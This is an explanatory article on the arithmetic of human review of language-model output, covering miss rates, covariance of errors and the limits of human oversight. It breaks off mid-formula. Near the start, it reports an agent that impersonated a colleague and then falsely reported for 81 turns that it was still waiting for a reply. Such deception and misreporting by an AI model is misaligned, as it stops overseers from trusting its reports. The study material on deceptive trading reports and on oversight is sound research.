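# Can a Language Model's Reliability Be Separated from That of the Person Who Checks It?

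## What happens when a person checks a language model's work

In human review of AI output, a person reads what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor reads a letter that software drafted from a patient's records, or a programmer reads a change that software proposed to a program. The reviewer can accept the output, correct it or reject it. Organisations use human review because they know the software makes mistakes and expect the reviewer to catch them.

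One way to test that expectation comes from safety engineering. Engineers who assess nuclear plants estimate how often a pump fails and how often an operator errs, then enter both probabilities into one calculation for the whole plant. Doing the same for a language model and its reviewer (the person who checks its output) would mean measuring how reliable each is, then computing how reliable they are together. This is difficult because the reviewer works on whatever the model has written, so the model's output determines which mistakes the reviewer has to find.

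### From draft to decision

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of existing writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This training makes the model's prose almost always fluent. It also makes true statements more likely but does not guarantee them, and a sentence that cites an invented court case can have the same grammar and assured tone as one that cites a real case.

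The same goes for agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can search files, send messages or run programs over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only those reports would have noticed nothing odd.

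Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft the letters that patients take home. One draft lists a blood thinner at 5 milligrams twice a day, but the dose in the patient's chart is 2.5. A doctor reviewing the draft can spot a contradiction in the text, or a dose that nobody would prescribe, just by reading it. But 5 milligrams is an ordinary dose, and nothing else in the letter contradicts it. The doctor has to open the chart to find the mistake, but that takes time, and most of the letters that morning have been fine. The doctor may or may not check the chart before accepting, correcting or rejecting the letter.

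The review can fail at any of these points. The doctor may skip the chart, read the wrong line, or lean towards the figure already on the page, which is a form of automation bias. The doctor may also notice that something is wrong but fix it badly. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing and fixing in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but in none of those did the response remove it. These figures need caution because the checkers were mostly other agents or tools, a language model did the annotation, and a sample of failures leaves out the runs that a good correction rescued.

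### Three arrangements

The letter went through the simplest arrangement, *approval of every output*, in which nothing takes effect until a person approves it. Programmers use this arrangement in pull requests, where a proposed change to a program waits until somebody merges it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents in real use or in pilots, and found the same arrangement outside code review. At one company, an agent diagnoses faults in running systems and suggests remedies, and engineers decide whether to carry them out.

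In *back-and-forth prompting*, the person asks, reads the answer, asks for a change and reads again. There may be ten drafts and no single moment of approval. The person also shapes what the model writes, so a mistake in the final text can come from a badly worded question. Mistakes are harder to count in this process because it is unclear which draft to count them in.

*Checking of a sample* means that the person inspects some outputs and lets the rest through. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second language model score its confidence in each answer. Experts receive the low-scoring answers and, to check the scoring, a random share of the high-scoring ones. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator. A third of them used a much rougher method, relying solely on small sets of "golden samples" that somebody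 inspected by hand. A sample that is large enough and resembles the rest of the outputs can give a fair estimate of how often the model errs, but checking it does not correct the wrong outputs outside it.

Real workplaces mix these arrangements. For example, a programmer may prompt an agent back and forth for an hour, open a pull request with the result, and have a colleague approve it.

### How much work rests on review

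The most quoted figure comes from a survey that Pan and colleagues ran between July and October 2025, in which 74% of deployed agent systems used human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so 74% is 23 people. They could choose several methods, so the answers show that about three quarters of the systems used human evaluation, but not that they depended on it "primarily", as the paper's abstract says. About half (52%) also named a language model as judge. Human evaluation in this survey covers testing during development as well as checks on live output. Another question, with 60 answers, gives a better idea of how long the systems ran without a person. It found that 68% took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47% took fewer than five.

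The volume has grown a great deal since 2025. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total and up from 17% in March, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Google stated in April 2026 that 75% of its new production code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Blake (2026) in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*.

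*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model of that name, found that some components of AI research are getting automated "but humans remain involved". People can be involved by steering the work as well as by checking it once it is finished, so this finding doesn't measure how often a person caught a mistake.

Coding agents have given reviewers more work. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that agents raised the amount of code developers produce but not the amount of software the firms ship. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of the study, reports that review times rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review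 capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026).

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in a comparison group of 228 developers whose projects had no agents. This suggests a wider change in how people build software, rather than agents making reviewers careless.

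Some of this review never happens. In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents worked at organisations that rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Amplifying, which keeps an index of coding agents on public GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of merged agent pull requests in the more substantial projects. The sample is only 268 pull requests and the index is still in preview, so the exact share may change, but the finding is enough to show that a policy of human approval does not guarantee that a person reads the change.

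### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 drafts and 100 of them contain an error that matters. The *model error rate* is 10%. A reviewer reads all 1,000, properly corrects 80 of the wrong ones, and accepts the other 20. The *miss rate*, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, is 20%. Each of those 20 contains an *escaped error*, which the model made and the reviewer let through. If nothing else goes wrong, 980 of the 1,000 final results are correct, so the *joint reliability* is 98%.

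Reviewers usually also doubt some drafts that were right. Say this reviewer objects to 30 of the 900 correct drafts, sends 21 back for a second attempt that comes out right again, and changes nine into wrong ones. All 30 are *false rejections*. The 21 only take extra time, but the nine add to the errors, so 29 final results are now wrong and joint reliability falls to 97.1%. A more suspicious reviewer might catch more of the 100 wrong drafts and spoil more of the 900 correct ones, which would raise joint reliability only if the extra corrections outnumbered the extra errors.

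Ignoring false rejections again, 20 of the 1,000 drafts went out with errors, or 2%. This is the model's error rate of 10% multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate of 20%, so a manager who took it for the model's error rate would underestimate that rate fivefold. A model with 40 wrong drafts and a reviewer who misses half of them would produce the same 2%, as would a model with 400 wrong drafts and a reviewer who misses one in twenty. The 2% therefore describes this model and this reviewer together, working on these drafts under this arrangement. If the reviewer had read only a random 100 of the 1,000 drafts, that sample would have held about ten wrong drafts, the reviewer would have caught about eight, and about 92 errors would have gone out.

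### Three meanings of "separate"

People who ask whether the model's reliability can be separated from the reviewer's may be asking any of three things.

They may want to *measure each part alone*. For the model, this means setting it tasks with known answers and counting the mistakes, but many teams have no such tasks. Three quarters of those that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked without a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on methods such as user feedback and trials of one version against another. If a team counts the reviewer's corrections as the model's mistakes, the result depends on the reviewer as well as the model. In the example, the reviewer corrected 80 drafts, so the firm would put the model's error rate at 8% when it is 10%. If a lazier reviewer had corrected only 50, the firm would put the same model's error rate at 5%.

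Measuring the reviewer alone is harder, because calculating a miss rate requires a source of wrong drafts. Pan and colleagues take their definition of reliability from a 1990 engineering standard: the chance that a system will run for a given time, in a given environment, without failing. For a reviewer, the model is a large part of the environment, so someone who catches 80% of one model's mistakes may not catch 80% of another's.

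Or they may want to *calculate the whole from the parts*. Suppose the hospital replaces its model with a better one that gets 50 drafts in 1,000 wrong. At the doctors' old miss rate of 20%, ten errors should escape, half as many as before. But if the new model only eliminates errors the doctors were already catching, such as misspelt names and impossible dates, the same 20 errors still escape. The miss rate has then doubled to 40%, though the doctors are as careful as before. For planning purposes, the two reliabilities are *separable* only if someone can measure each alone and calculate the correct joint figure from the two results.

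The last meaning is about *crediting or blaming one part* for the result. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds that a merged change later received a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Where a person had looked at the change before it was merged, many of those fixes presumably corrected errors that person had missed. The agents may have written worse code, the reviewers may have missed more of its errors, or nobody may have read it, and the ratio gives no way to divide the blame among these explanations.

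More detailed records help, but they do not always settle where a fault lies. Wang and colleagues had the complete log of each failed run, and in 37 of 88 cases they placed the origin of the fault earlier than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. They may both be right, because Wang and colleagues were looking for the first point at which things went wrong, and the labellers for the step whose correction would have saved the run. The wrong dose in the hospital letter can likewise be traced to the model, which wrote it, or to the doctor, who had the last chance to stop it. Credit is no easier to assign. On one view, it belongs to the reviewer even when the draft was right from the start, because the reviewer vouches for it.

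## Calculating the reliability of the pair from its two parts

The calculation is easiest when a reviewer accepts correct drafts with the same probability, *a*, and wrong drafts with the same probability, *f*, whichever model wrote them. Then *a* and *f* describe the reviewer alone, and the only other figure needed is how often the model is right.

The formula is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Review lets through a fraction *a* of the correct drafts and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, so:

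odds that an accepted draft is correct = odds that the model is right × *a*/*f*

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, with the reviewer's acceptance as the evidence. If a reviewer accepts every correct draft and 20% of the wrong ones, *a*/*f* is 5. A model that is right 25% of the time has odds of 1 to 3, which review raises to 5 to 3, so 62.5% of the accepted drafts are correct. For a model that is right 90% of the time, odds of 9 to 1 become 45 to 1, so 97.8% of the accepted drafts are correct.

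So with the same careful reviewer, almost all of the strong model's accepted drafts are correct, but more than a third of the weak model's are wrong. For 97.8% of the weak model's accepted drafts to be correct, the reviewer would have to accept only one in 135 of its wrong drafts, instead of one in five. Rejected drafts also need rewriting. Out of 1,000 drafts from the weak model, the reviewer would catch 600 wrong ones. Correcting all 600 properly would raise joint reliability to 85%, but the reviewer would have corrected 600 of the 850 drafts that ended up right.

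Bayes' theorem holds for any pair of model and reviewer. The phrase "whatever the model" is doubtful, because *f* depends on which mistakes the reviewer has to find.

### Tasks that are hard for both

A doctor who reviews a model's letters may catch nearly every misspelt name but far fewer plausible wrong doses, and the model's error rate also varies from letter to letter. For a single task, the probability that an error escapes review is the model's chance of making an error times the reviewer's chance of missing it once made. Over many tasks, the escape probability is the average of these products.

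The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The gap is the *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high on the same tasks and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. To calculate it, take how far each quantity lies from its own average on a task, multiply the two distances, and average the results over all tasks. Multiplying out that definition leaves the average product minus the product of the averages, so:

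escape probability = mean model error rate × mean miss rate + covariance of the two across tasks

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses this equation for software that one AI system writes and another system or a person checks. It also applies to the hospital's letters. Suppose half of them are routine and half are complicated. The model gets 2% of the routine letters wrong and 18% of the complicated ones, an average of 10%. The doctors would miss 5% of errors in routine letters and 35% in complicated ones, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages gives 2%, or 20 escaped errors in 1,000 letters. The true figure is half of 0.02 × 0.05 plus half of 0.18 × 0.35, which is 3.2%, or 32 escaped errors, and the additional 12 come from the covariance.

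If the hospital measured the doctors' miss rate on the model's own wrong letters, it would find 32% rather than 20%, because nine tenths of those letters are complicated ones. Multiplying 10% by 32% gives exactly 3.2%. This multiplication always works, but only because the 32% already includes the overlap between the model's errors and the errors the doctors tend to miss, so it would be the wrong figure for another model. To measure dependence, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the author's own errors by the checker's miss rate on errors inserted without reference to the author. Here the ratio is 32/20, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would indicate independent errors.

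Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies averages in a similar setting. An AI system looks for laboratory hazards alongside a researcher, and safety fails only when both miss the same hazard. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, Radpour puts their joint failure rate at 8%. This assumes that their misses overlap only as much as they would by chance. The averages alone allow any joint rate from 0 to 20%. Out of 1,000 hazards, the researcher misses 200 and the AI misses 400. If the AI misses all 200 that the researcher missed, it adds nothing and the joint rate is 20%. If it catches all 200, the joint rate is 0.

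Radpour says that the benefit depends on uncorrelated errors and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case. But Radpour then assumes, without measuring the overlap, that an AI in an advisory or auditing role makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. The 8% figure depends entirely on that assumption.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions side by side and taking a majority vote. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses, and they fail independently, both fail only once in a million.

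Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that multiplication is correct. They imagined a large population of programmers and measured the difficulty of each possible input by the proportion who would write a program that fails on it. If 30% of programmers get an input wrong, the chance that two programmers picked at random and working separately both get it wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, as independence requires. But users supply many different inputs. Across all of them, the chance that both programs fail is the average of the squared difficulties, which exceeds the square of the average difficulty by the variance of the difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that programs written this way fail independently if and only if all the inputs that come up are equally hard.

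They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, although neither coin affects the other. If one coin lands tails, the 0.6 condition probably applies, so the other is a little more likely to land tails too.

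The difference can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every version handles 99% of the inputs correctly, and all the failures come from the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability of about 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037, roughly 110 times as high. Once one version has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing, because the input is almost certainly from the difficult 1%.

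Drafting and reviewing are different jobs, so the tasks that are hard for the model aren't necessarily hard for the reviewer. But Ghanem points out that if the same features make a task harder for both, the covariance can't be negative. A long, contradictory patient record might make the model more likely to write the wrong dose and the doctor more likely to miss it.

The covariance can also be negative, which makes the pair more reliable than it would be if its parts failed independently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that their versions could in principle do better than independent ones. In the hospital example, suppose the doctors' two miss rates were swapped, to 35% of errors in routine letters and 5% in complicated ones. Both averages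 would stay the same, but only eight errors in 1,000 letters would escape. Real reviewers and models have to be measured on the same tasks to find out which of these cases they resemble.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

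Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the versions had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson recorded, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were unrelated to the task's wording. For example, three points lie on a straight line at two different angles, and more than one programmer remembered only one of them. Two versions with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and all 37 cases were among the 231. The programmers also gave "surprisingly similar" answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the problem were hardest.

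The experiment used one problem and short programs, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The result disproves independence for these programs without giving a figure that others could reuse. But Ghanem reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with 48 versions written by coding agents built on 23 different models. These versions also failed together to a substantial degree, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

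Second opinions still helped on average in both experiments. Littlewood and colleagues point out that Knight and Leveson's majority-vote groups of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. In the 2026 experiment, majority voting among three cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Overlapping errors reduced the benefit and made it hard to predict. Some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

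### When one part only checks the other

These results may not apply to human review, because the programmers all did the same job, whereas a reviewer reads a finished draft, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Engineers have made the same argument for *checkers*, small programs that monitor a larger one and raise an alarm when its output looks wrong. They argue that a checker does a different job from the main program, so it should make different mistakes.

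Popov and Strigini (2010) examined this argument in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. They agree that a checker may well be cheaper or catch more errors than a second full version. But their formula for the probability of an undetected failure also contains a covariance term, which can be positive or negative, so leaving it out can make the system look more or less reliable than it is.

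A checker's *coverage* is the share of failures it catches, or one minus its miss rate. Popov and Strigini go further and show that nobody can define coverage without naming the program to be checked, or at least a range of possible programs, because the program determines which wrong outputs the checker sees. In principle, changing the program can move the coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but anyone who reuses an old figure needs a reason to think it has stayed about the same.

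Improving the main program can therefore make the whole system worse, if a repair removes a fault that the checker always caught and introduces a rarer one that it can't detect. When the hospital's better model halved the number of wrong letters to 50 in 1,000, the same 20 errors could still escape. If 30 of those 50 letters contained a plausible dose that nobody compares with the chart, at least 30 errors would escape. Popov and Strigini find only one kind of improvement that is known in advance to be safe, in which the new version gets right every input that the old one did and some that the old one got wrong.

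Multiplication gives a safe upper bound in one special case. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) consider safety systems, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, in which either of two channels can do the job alone. One channel is complex and sometimes fails. The other is so simple that it may have no relevant fault. They multiply the probability that the complex channel fails on a given occasion by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it has such a fault. If these are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the probability that both channels fail on a given occasion is at most one in 100,000. The complex channel's failure on one occasion is no evidence about whether the simple channel was built with a fault, so a difficult occasion can't make both events more likely. The bound holds even if an imperfect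 simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

This treatment might suit a very simple automatic check, such as one that compares each dose in a letter with the chart. A human reviewer does not qualify, because nobody could plausibly claim that a person will never miss an error. Assessors also have to estimate the two probabilities, and Littlewood and Rushby warn that an assessor's uncertainty about one may depend on their uncertainty about the other.

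### A reader and a detection tool

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this way of thinking to a person working with a machine. The machine marks places on a breast X-ray that may show cancer. An expert, called the *reader*, examines the X-ray and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The calculation covers only patients who do have cancer, so the machine fails when it marks nothing relevant, and the reader fails when they do not recall the patient.

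Strigini and colleagues first considered a model in which the reader studies the X-ray alone and then looks at the marks. If the reader notices the cancer or it is marked, the reader goes on to judge it. The chance that the reader overlooks the cancer and the chance that it isn't marked could then be multiplied, provided that the errors were independent. They decided against this model because readers may not notice and judge in separate steps, and nobody could be sure that readers formed a view before looking at the marks.

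The model they preferred makes no assumption about how the marks affect the reader. It uses two human failure rates, one for cases where the machine is right and one for cases where it is wrong. The difference between them is *t*. For one kind of case:

P(human fails) = P(human fails given that the machine is right) + P(machine is wrong) × *t*

If *t* is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right. If *t* is 0, the reader fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. The reader may still do worse than without the machine, because even marks that the reader has learned to disregard can be distracting.

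The same equation applies to a reviewer checking a draft. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer missed 20% of the wrong ones and spoiled 1% of the correct ones. So *t* is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the share of wrong results is 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.19, or 2.9%, which matches the 29 wrong results in that example.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures. They divide cases into easy and difficult. Difficult cases make up 20% of a controlled trial but only 10% of cases in the field, meaning ordinary clinical use.

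| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of cases in the field | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Machine fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Human fails when the machine is right | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Human fails when the machine is wrong | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| *t* | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Human fails overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Weighting the bottom row by the shares in the field gives a failure rate of 0.189, so the reader fails to recall almost 19 in every 100 patients with cancer. In the field, the machine fails on 10.4% of cases, the average *t* is 0.086, and the reader's average failure rate when the machine is right is 16.6%. Putting only these averages into the equation again gives the wrong answer, 0.175. The difference of 0.014 is the covariance between the machine's failure rate and *t*, which is positive because the machine fails most often on the cases where the reader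 depends on it most.

Suppose engineers can make the machine ten times less likely to fail, but only on one kind of case. Easy cases may look like the better choice because they are nine times as common in the field.

| Machine | Human fails, trial | Human fails, field |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Ten times better on easy cases | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times better on difficult cases | 0.198 | 0.171 |
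| Perfect on all cases | 0.192 | 0.166 |

Improving the machine on easy cases hardly changes the pair's reliability, because the reader does almost as well on those cases when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The gain from improving it on difficult cases is about eight times as large before rounding. So a language model with fewer errors overall may be a worse choice than another if its remaining errors are ones the reader can't find without help.

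The last row of the table, calculated from the same figures, shows the lowest failure rate that improving the machine alone could achieve. Even if the machine never failed, the reader would still fail to recall 16.6% of patients with cancer, because the reader sometimes makes the wrong decision when the marks are right. If the reader failed four percentage points less often on easy cases, whether or not the machine was right, the failure rate in the field would drop to 15.3% with no change to the machine, a larger improvement than a perfect machine would bring.

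When a person reviews drafts, the floor is the rate at which they turn correct drafts into wrong ones. That rate was 1% in the example of 1,000 drafts, so even with a perfect model, ten of the 1,000 results would be wrong if the reviewer kept introducing errors at the same rate.

### From the trial to the field

The trial's figure of 0.235 is too high for the field because the trial had twice the proportion of difficult cases. Trials often have an unusual mix of cases. In breast screening, for example, fewer than 1% of the women who attend have cancer, so an experiment that used ordinary cases would take far too long. Reweighting corrects for the difference by applying the field's proportions to the trial's failure rate for each kind of case. This works only if the trial recorded those rates separately, because an overall failure rate can't be converted.

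Reweighting works only if the cases within each class are about equally hard in the trial and in the field, which Strigini and colleagues say will often be difficult to establish. A badly chosen class can also produce a false *t*. If a class of 100 cases contains 50 on which machine and reader always succeed and 50 on which both always fail, the data will show a *t* of 1, as though the reader followed the machine completely. But the reader might be ignoring the machine, in which case a better machine would not change the reader's results.

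Strigini and colleagues warn that changing the machine may also change the human's failure rates. Readers who notice the machine has become more dependable may grow less attentive, so the calculation is a good guide only for small changes to the machine. If the machine became ten times better on difficult cases, a rise of about two percentage points in the reader's failure rate on easy cases would cancel the gain. They thought readers in breast screening might not become less attentive, because cancers are rare and the machine misses few of them, so readers may never see enough failures to notice an improvement. Someone who reviews dozens of a language model's drafts a day gets a much better idea of how often it is wrong.

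### When the two reliabilities are separable

Suppose a hospital has one figure for the model, its error rate, and two for the reviewer: how often a wrong draft is still wrong after review, and how often a correct draft ends up wrong. As before, *t* is the first of the reviewer's figures minus the second. Unless several mistakes happen to cancel out, the hospital can calculate the joint reliability from these averages only if all of the following are true:

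1. The covariance between the model's error rate and *t* across tasks is zero. This is certain if the model errs equally often on every task, or if *t* is the same on every task. Otherwise it would be a coincidence.
2. The wrong drafts in the reviewer's test are as hard to spot and to correct as the ones this model produces, and the correct drafts are as easy to spoil.
3. The reviewer works in the same way during the test as in daily use, and continues to do so when another model supplies the drafts.
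4. The model's test, the reviewer's test and daily use all contain the same mix of tasks.

The covariance does not have to be zero if the hospital can sort its letters into classes within which the rates hardly vary. It can then do the calculation for each class and add up the results, as Strigini and colleagues did for easy and difficult X-rays. If the mix of tasks changes, the hospital can reweight the classes, as long as it knows the new mix. In practice, separating the two reliabilities therefore takes a table of rates by class for the model and another for the reviewer, rather than a single percentage for each.

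Reweighting doesn't help if the new model makes a different kind of mistake, or if the reviewer starts to work differently. Popov and Strigini describe a case where an old figure does carry over. To test how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind. The faults come more often but in the same proportions, so the share that the computer handles should stay the same. No such physical argument applies to programming faults inserted by hand, or to errors planted in a letter, unless the planted errors resemble those the model really makes. Without good evidence of that resemblance, the hospital has to give the new model's drafts to its own doctors and count the errors they miss.

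## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how far the errors of people and models overlap by having both answer the same questions separately and comparing their mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of overseeing an AI system. Some questions ask whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others ask for obscure facts, or which of two replies a user preferred.

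Shi and colleagues hired 416 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, and collected 35,613 judgments. Three people answered each question alone, three more answered it with one kind of help from a model, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group counted as a committee's answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

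Working alone, the committees got 62.5% of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3%. Their answers combined as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13% of the questions, or about 515. They were both wrong on 22%, or about 870. The difference of nine percentage points is the covariance from the previous section.

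The committees were right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, but on only 36.7% of those it got wrong. Their overall score of 62.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often they could correct Sonnet's errors.

People still correctly answered many questions that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would score 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. If the two sides' errors were independent, that score would be 87%. The results for Gemini were similar. The committees were right on 36.2% of the questions it got wrong, and always picking the right answer when either side had it would give a score of 76.6%.

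These figures describe unusually hard questions. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more. The model scored 95.8% on one excluded dataset, about hidden backdoors in programs. The mistakes of a model that errs on 3% of its drafts may overlap with people's mistakes more or less than these figures show.

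Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the reference answers in each dataset to be correct, so up to 10% could be wrong. If a person and a model both give the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, they count as sharing an error. In the dataset about preferred replies, the "right" answer is the one the original user preferred, but the question omits the earlier conversation that might explain that preference.

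Most drafts also have one reviewer rather than three. On the held-out questions about cultural knowledge, committees scored 71.0% but individuals averaged only 60.2%.

### Mistakes in different directions

The overlap in mistakes differed greatly between tasks. On household instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Among the safe instructions, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. People were too cautious and Sonnet was too permissive, so a human reviewer would be most useful for catching unsafe instructions.

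In another task, people and Sonnet judged whether an AI trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive after the agent had received insider tips. Here Sonnet was more likely than people to call a report deceptive. It mislabeled 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people mislabeled only two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and it missed none that people caught.

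A less accurate source can still give a useful second opinion. People scored lower overall than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. This was because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

### What happened when the model helped

In real review, the person sees the model's work before judging it. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help that are closer to this. In *Top-N*, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from just taking the one it rated most likely. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

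| | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Top-N: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Delegation: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Delegation: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Top-N hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, but it made them much worse on the questions where Sonnet was wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet gets 347 wrong. Committees working alone are right on about 127 of those, and committees with Top-N on about 71. That is a loss of 56, or more than 40% of the corrections that people could have made. On the 653 questions that Sonnet gets right, Top-N adds about 48 correct answers, so the net loss is eight in 1,000, or 0.8 points. Someone who always chose correctly between the committee's answer and Sonnet's would reach about 72% with Top-N, down from 78% without it.

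People tend to lean towards advice, and the insider-trading reports give an example. One report disclosed that the agent had taken a tip into account, so the correct answer was that it was not deceptive. All three unaided people said so. All three people with Top-N saw that answer listed next to one that accused the agent of hiding its reasons. They chose the accusation, which was the model's answer, though they were less confident than the unaided group.

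Delegation left people less to do than its design suggests. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work. Delegation could also cause mistakes that the model had not made. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the screen showed only its intermediate steps. Three people each started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director. Of the three who had worked alone, one had found Refn.

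These comparisons may not reflect the effect of help alone. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. For the household instructions, 11 people gave all the unaided answers and 43 gave those with delegation. The models that helped people also had no web search, while the models that Shi and colleagues scored had it on two of the datasets. This difference may explain part of the 26-point drop in accuracy on obscure facts with Top-N.

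Shi and colleagues found and corrected two problems in routine data handling that had distorted the results. Some unaided committees had about seven members instead of three, which made people look better without help. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of their format, which made people look worse without help.

The participants also answered questions rather than editing a letter or approving a change to a program, and most of the tasks did not call on their profession. A doctor who can consult a chart might do much better than 36.7% on a model's errors, or worse if the draft looks finished. The experiment is evidence that people's errors move towards a model's when they work with its suggestions, but we can't use it to estimate the miss rate in any particular workplace.

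### Why choosing between two answers gained so little

Shi and colleagues had software choose between an answer from a model and an answer from people, which could have gained almost 13 points. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment of that measure, and model and human answers. For each, they used the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which favors the method. Even so, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

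The arithmetic of choosing explains why this is hard:

accuracy after choosing = model's accuracy + errors corrected by switching to people − correct answers lost by switching to people

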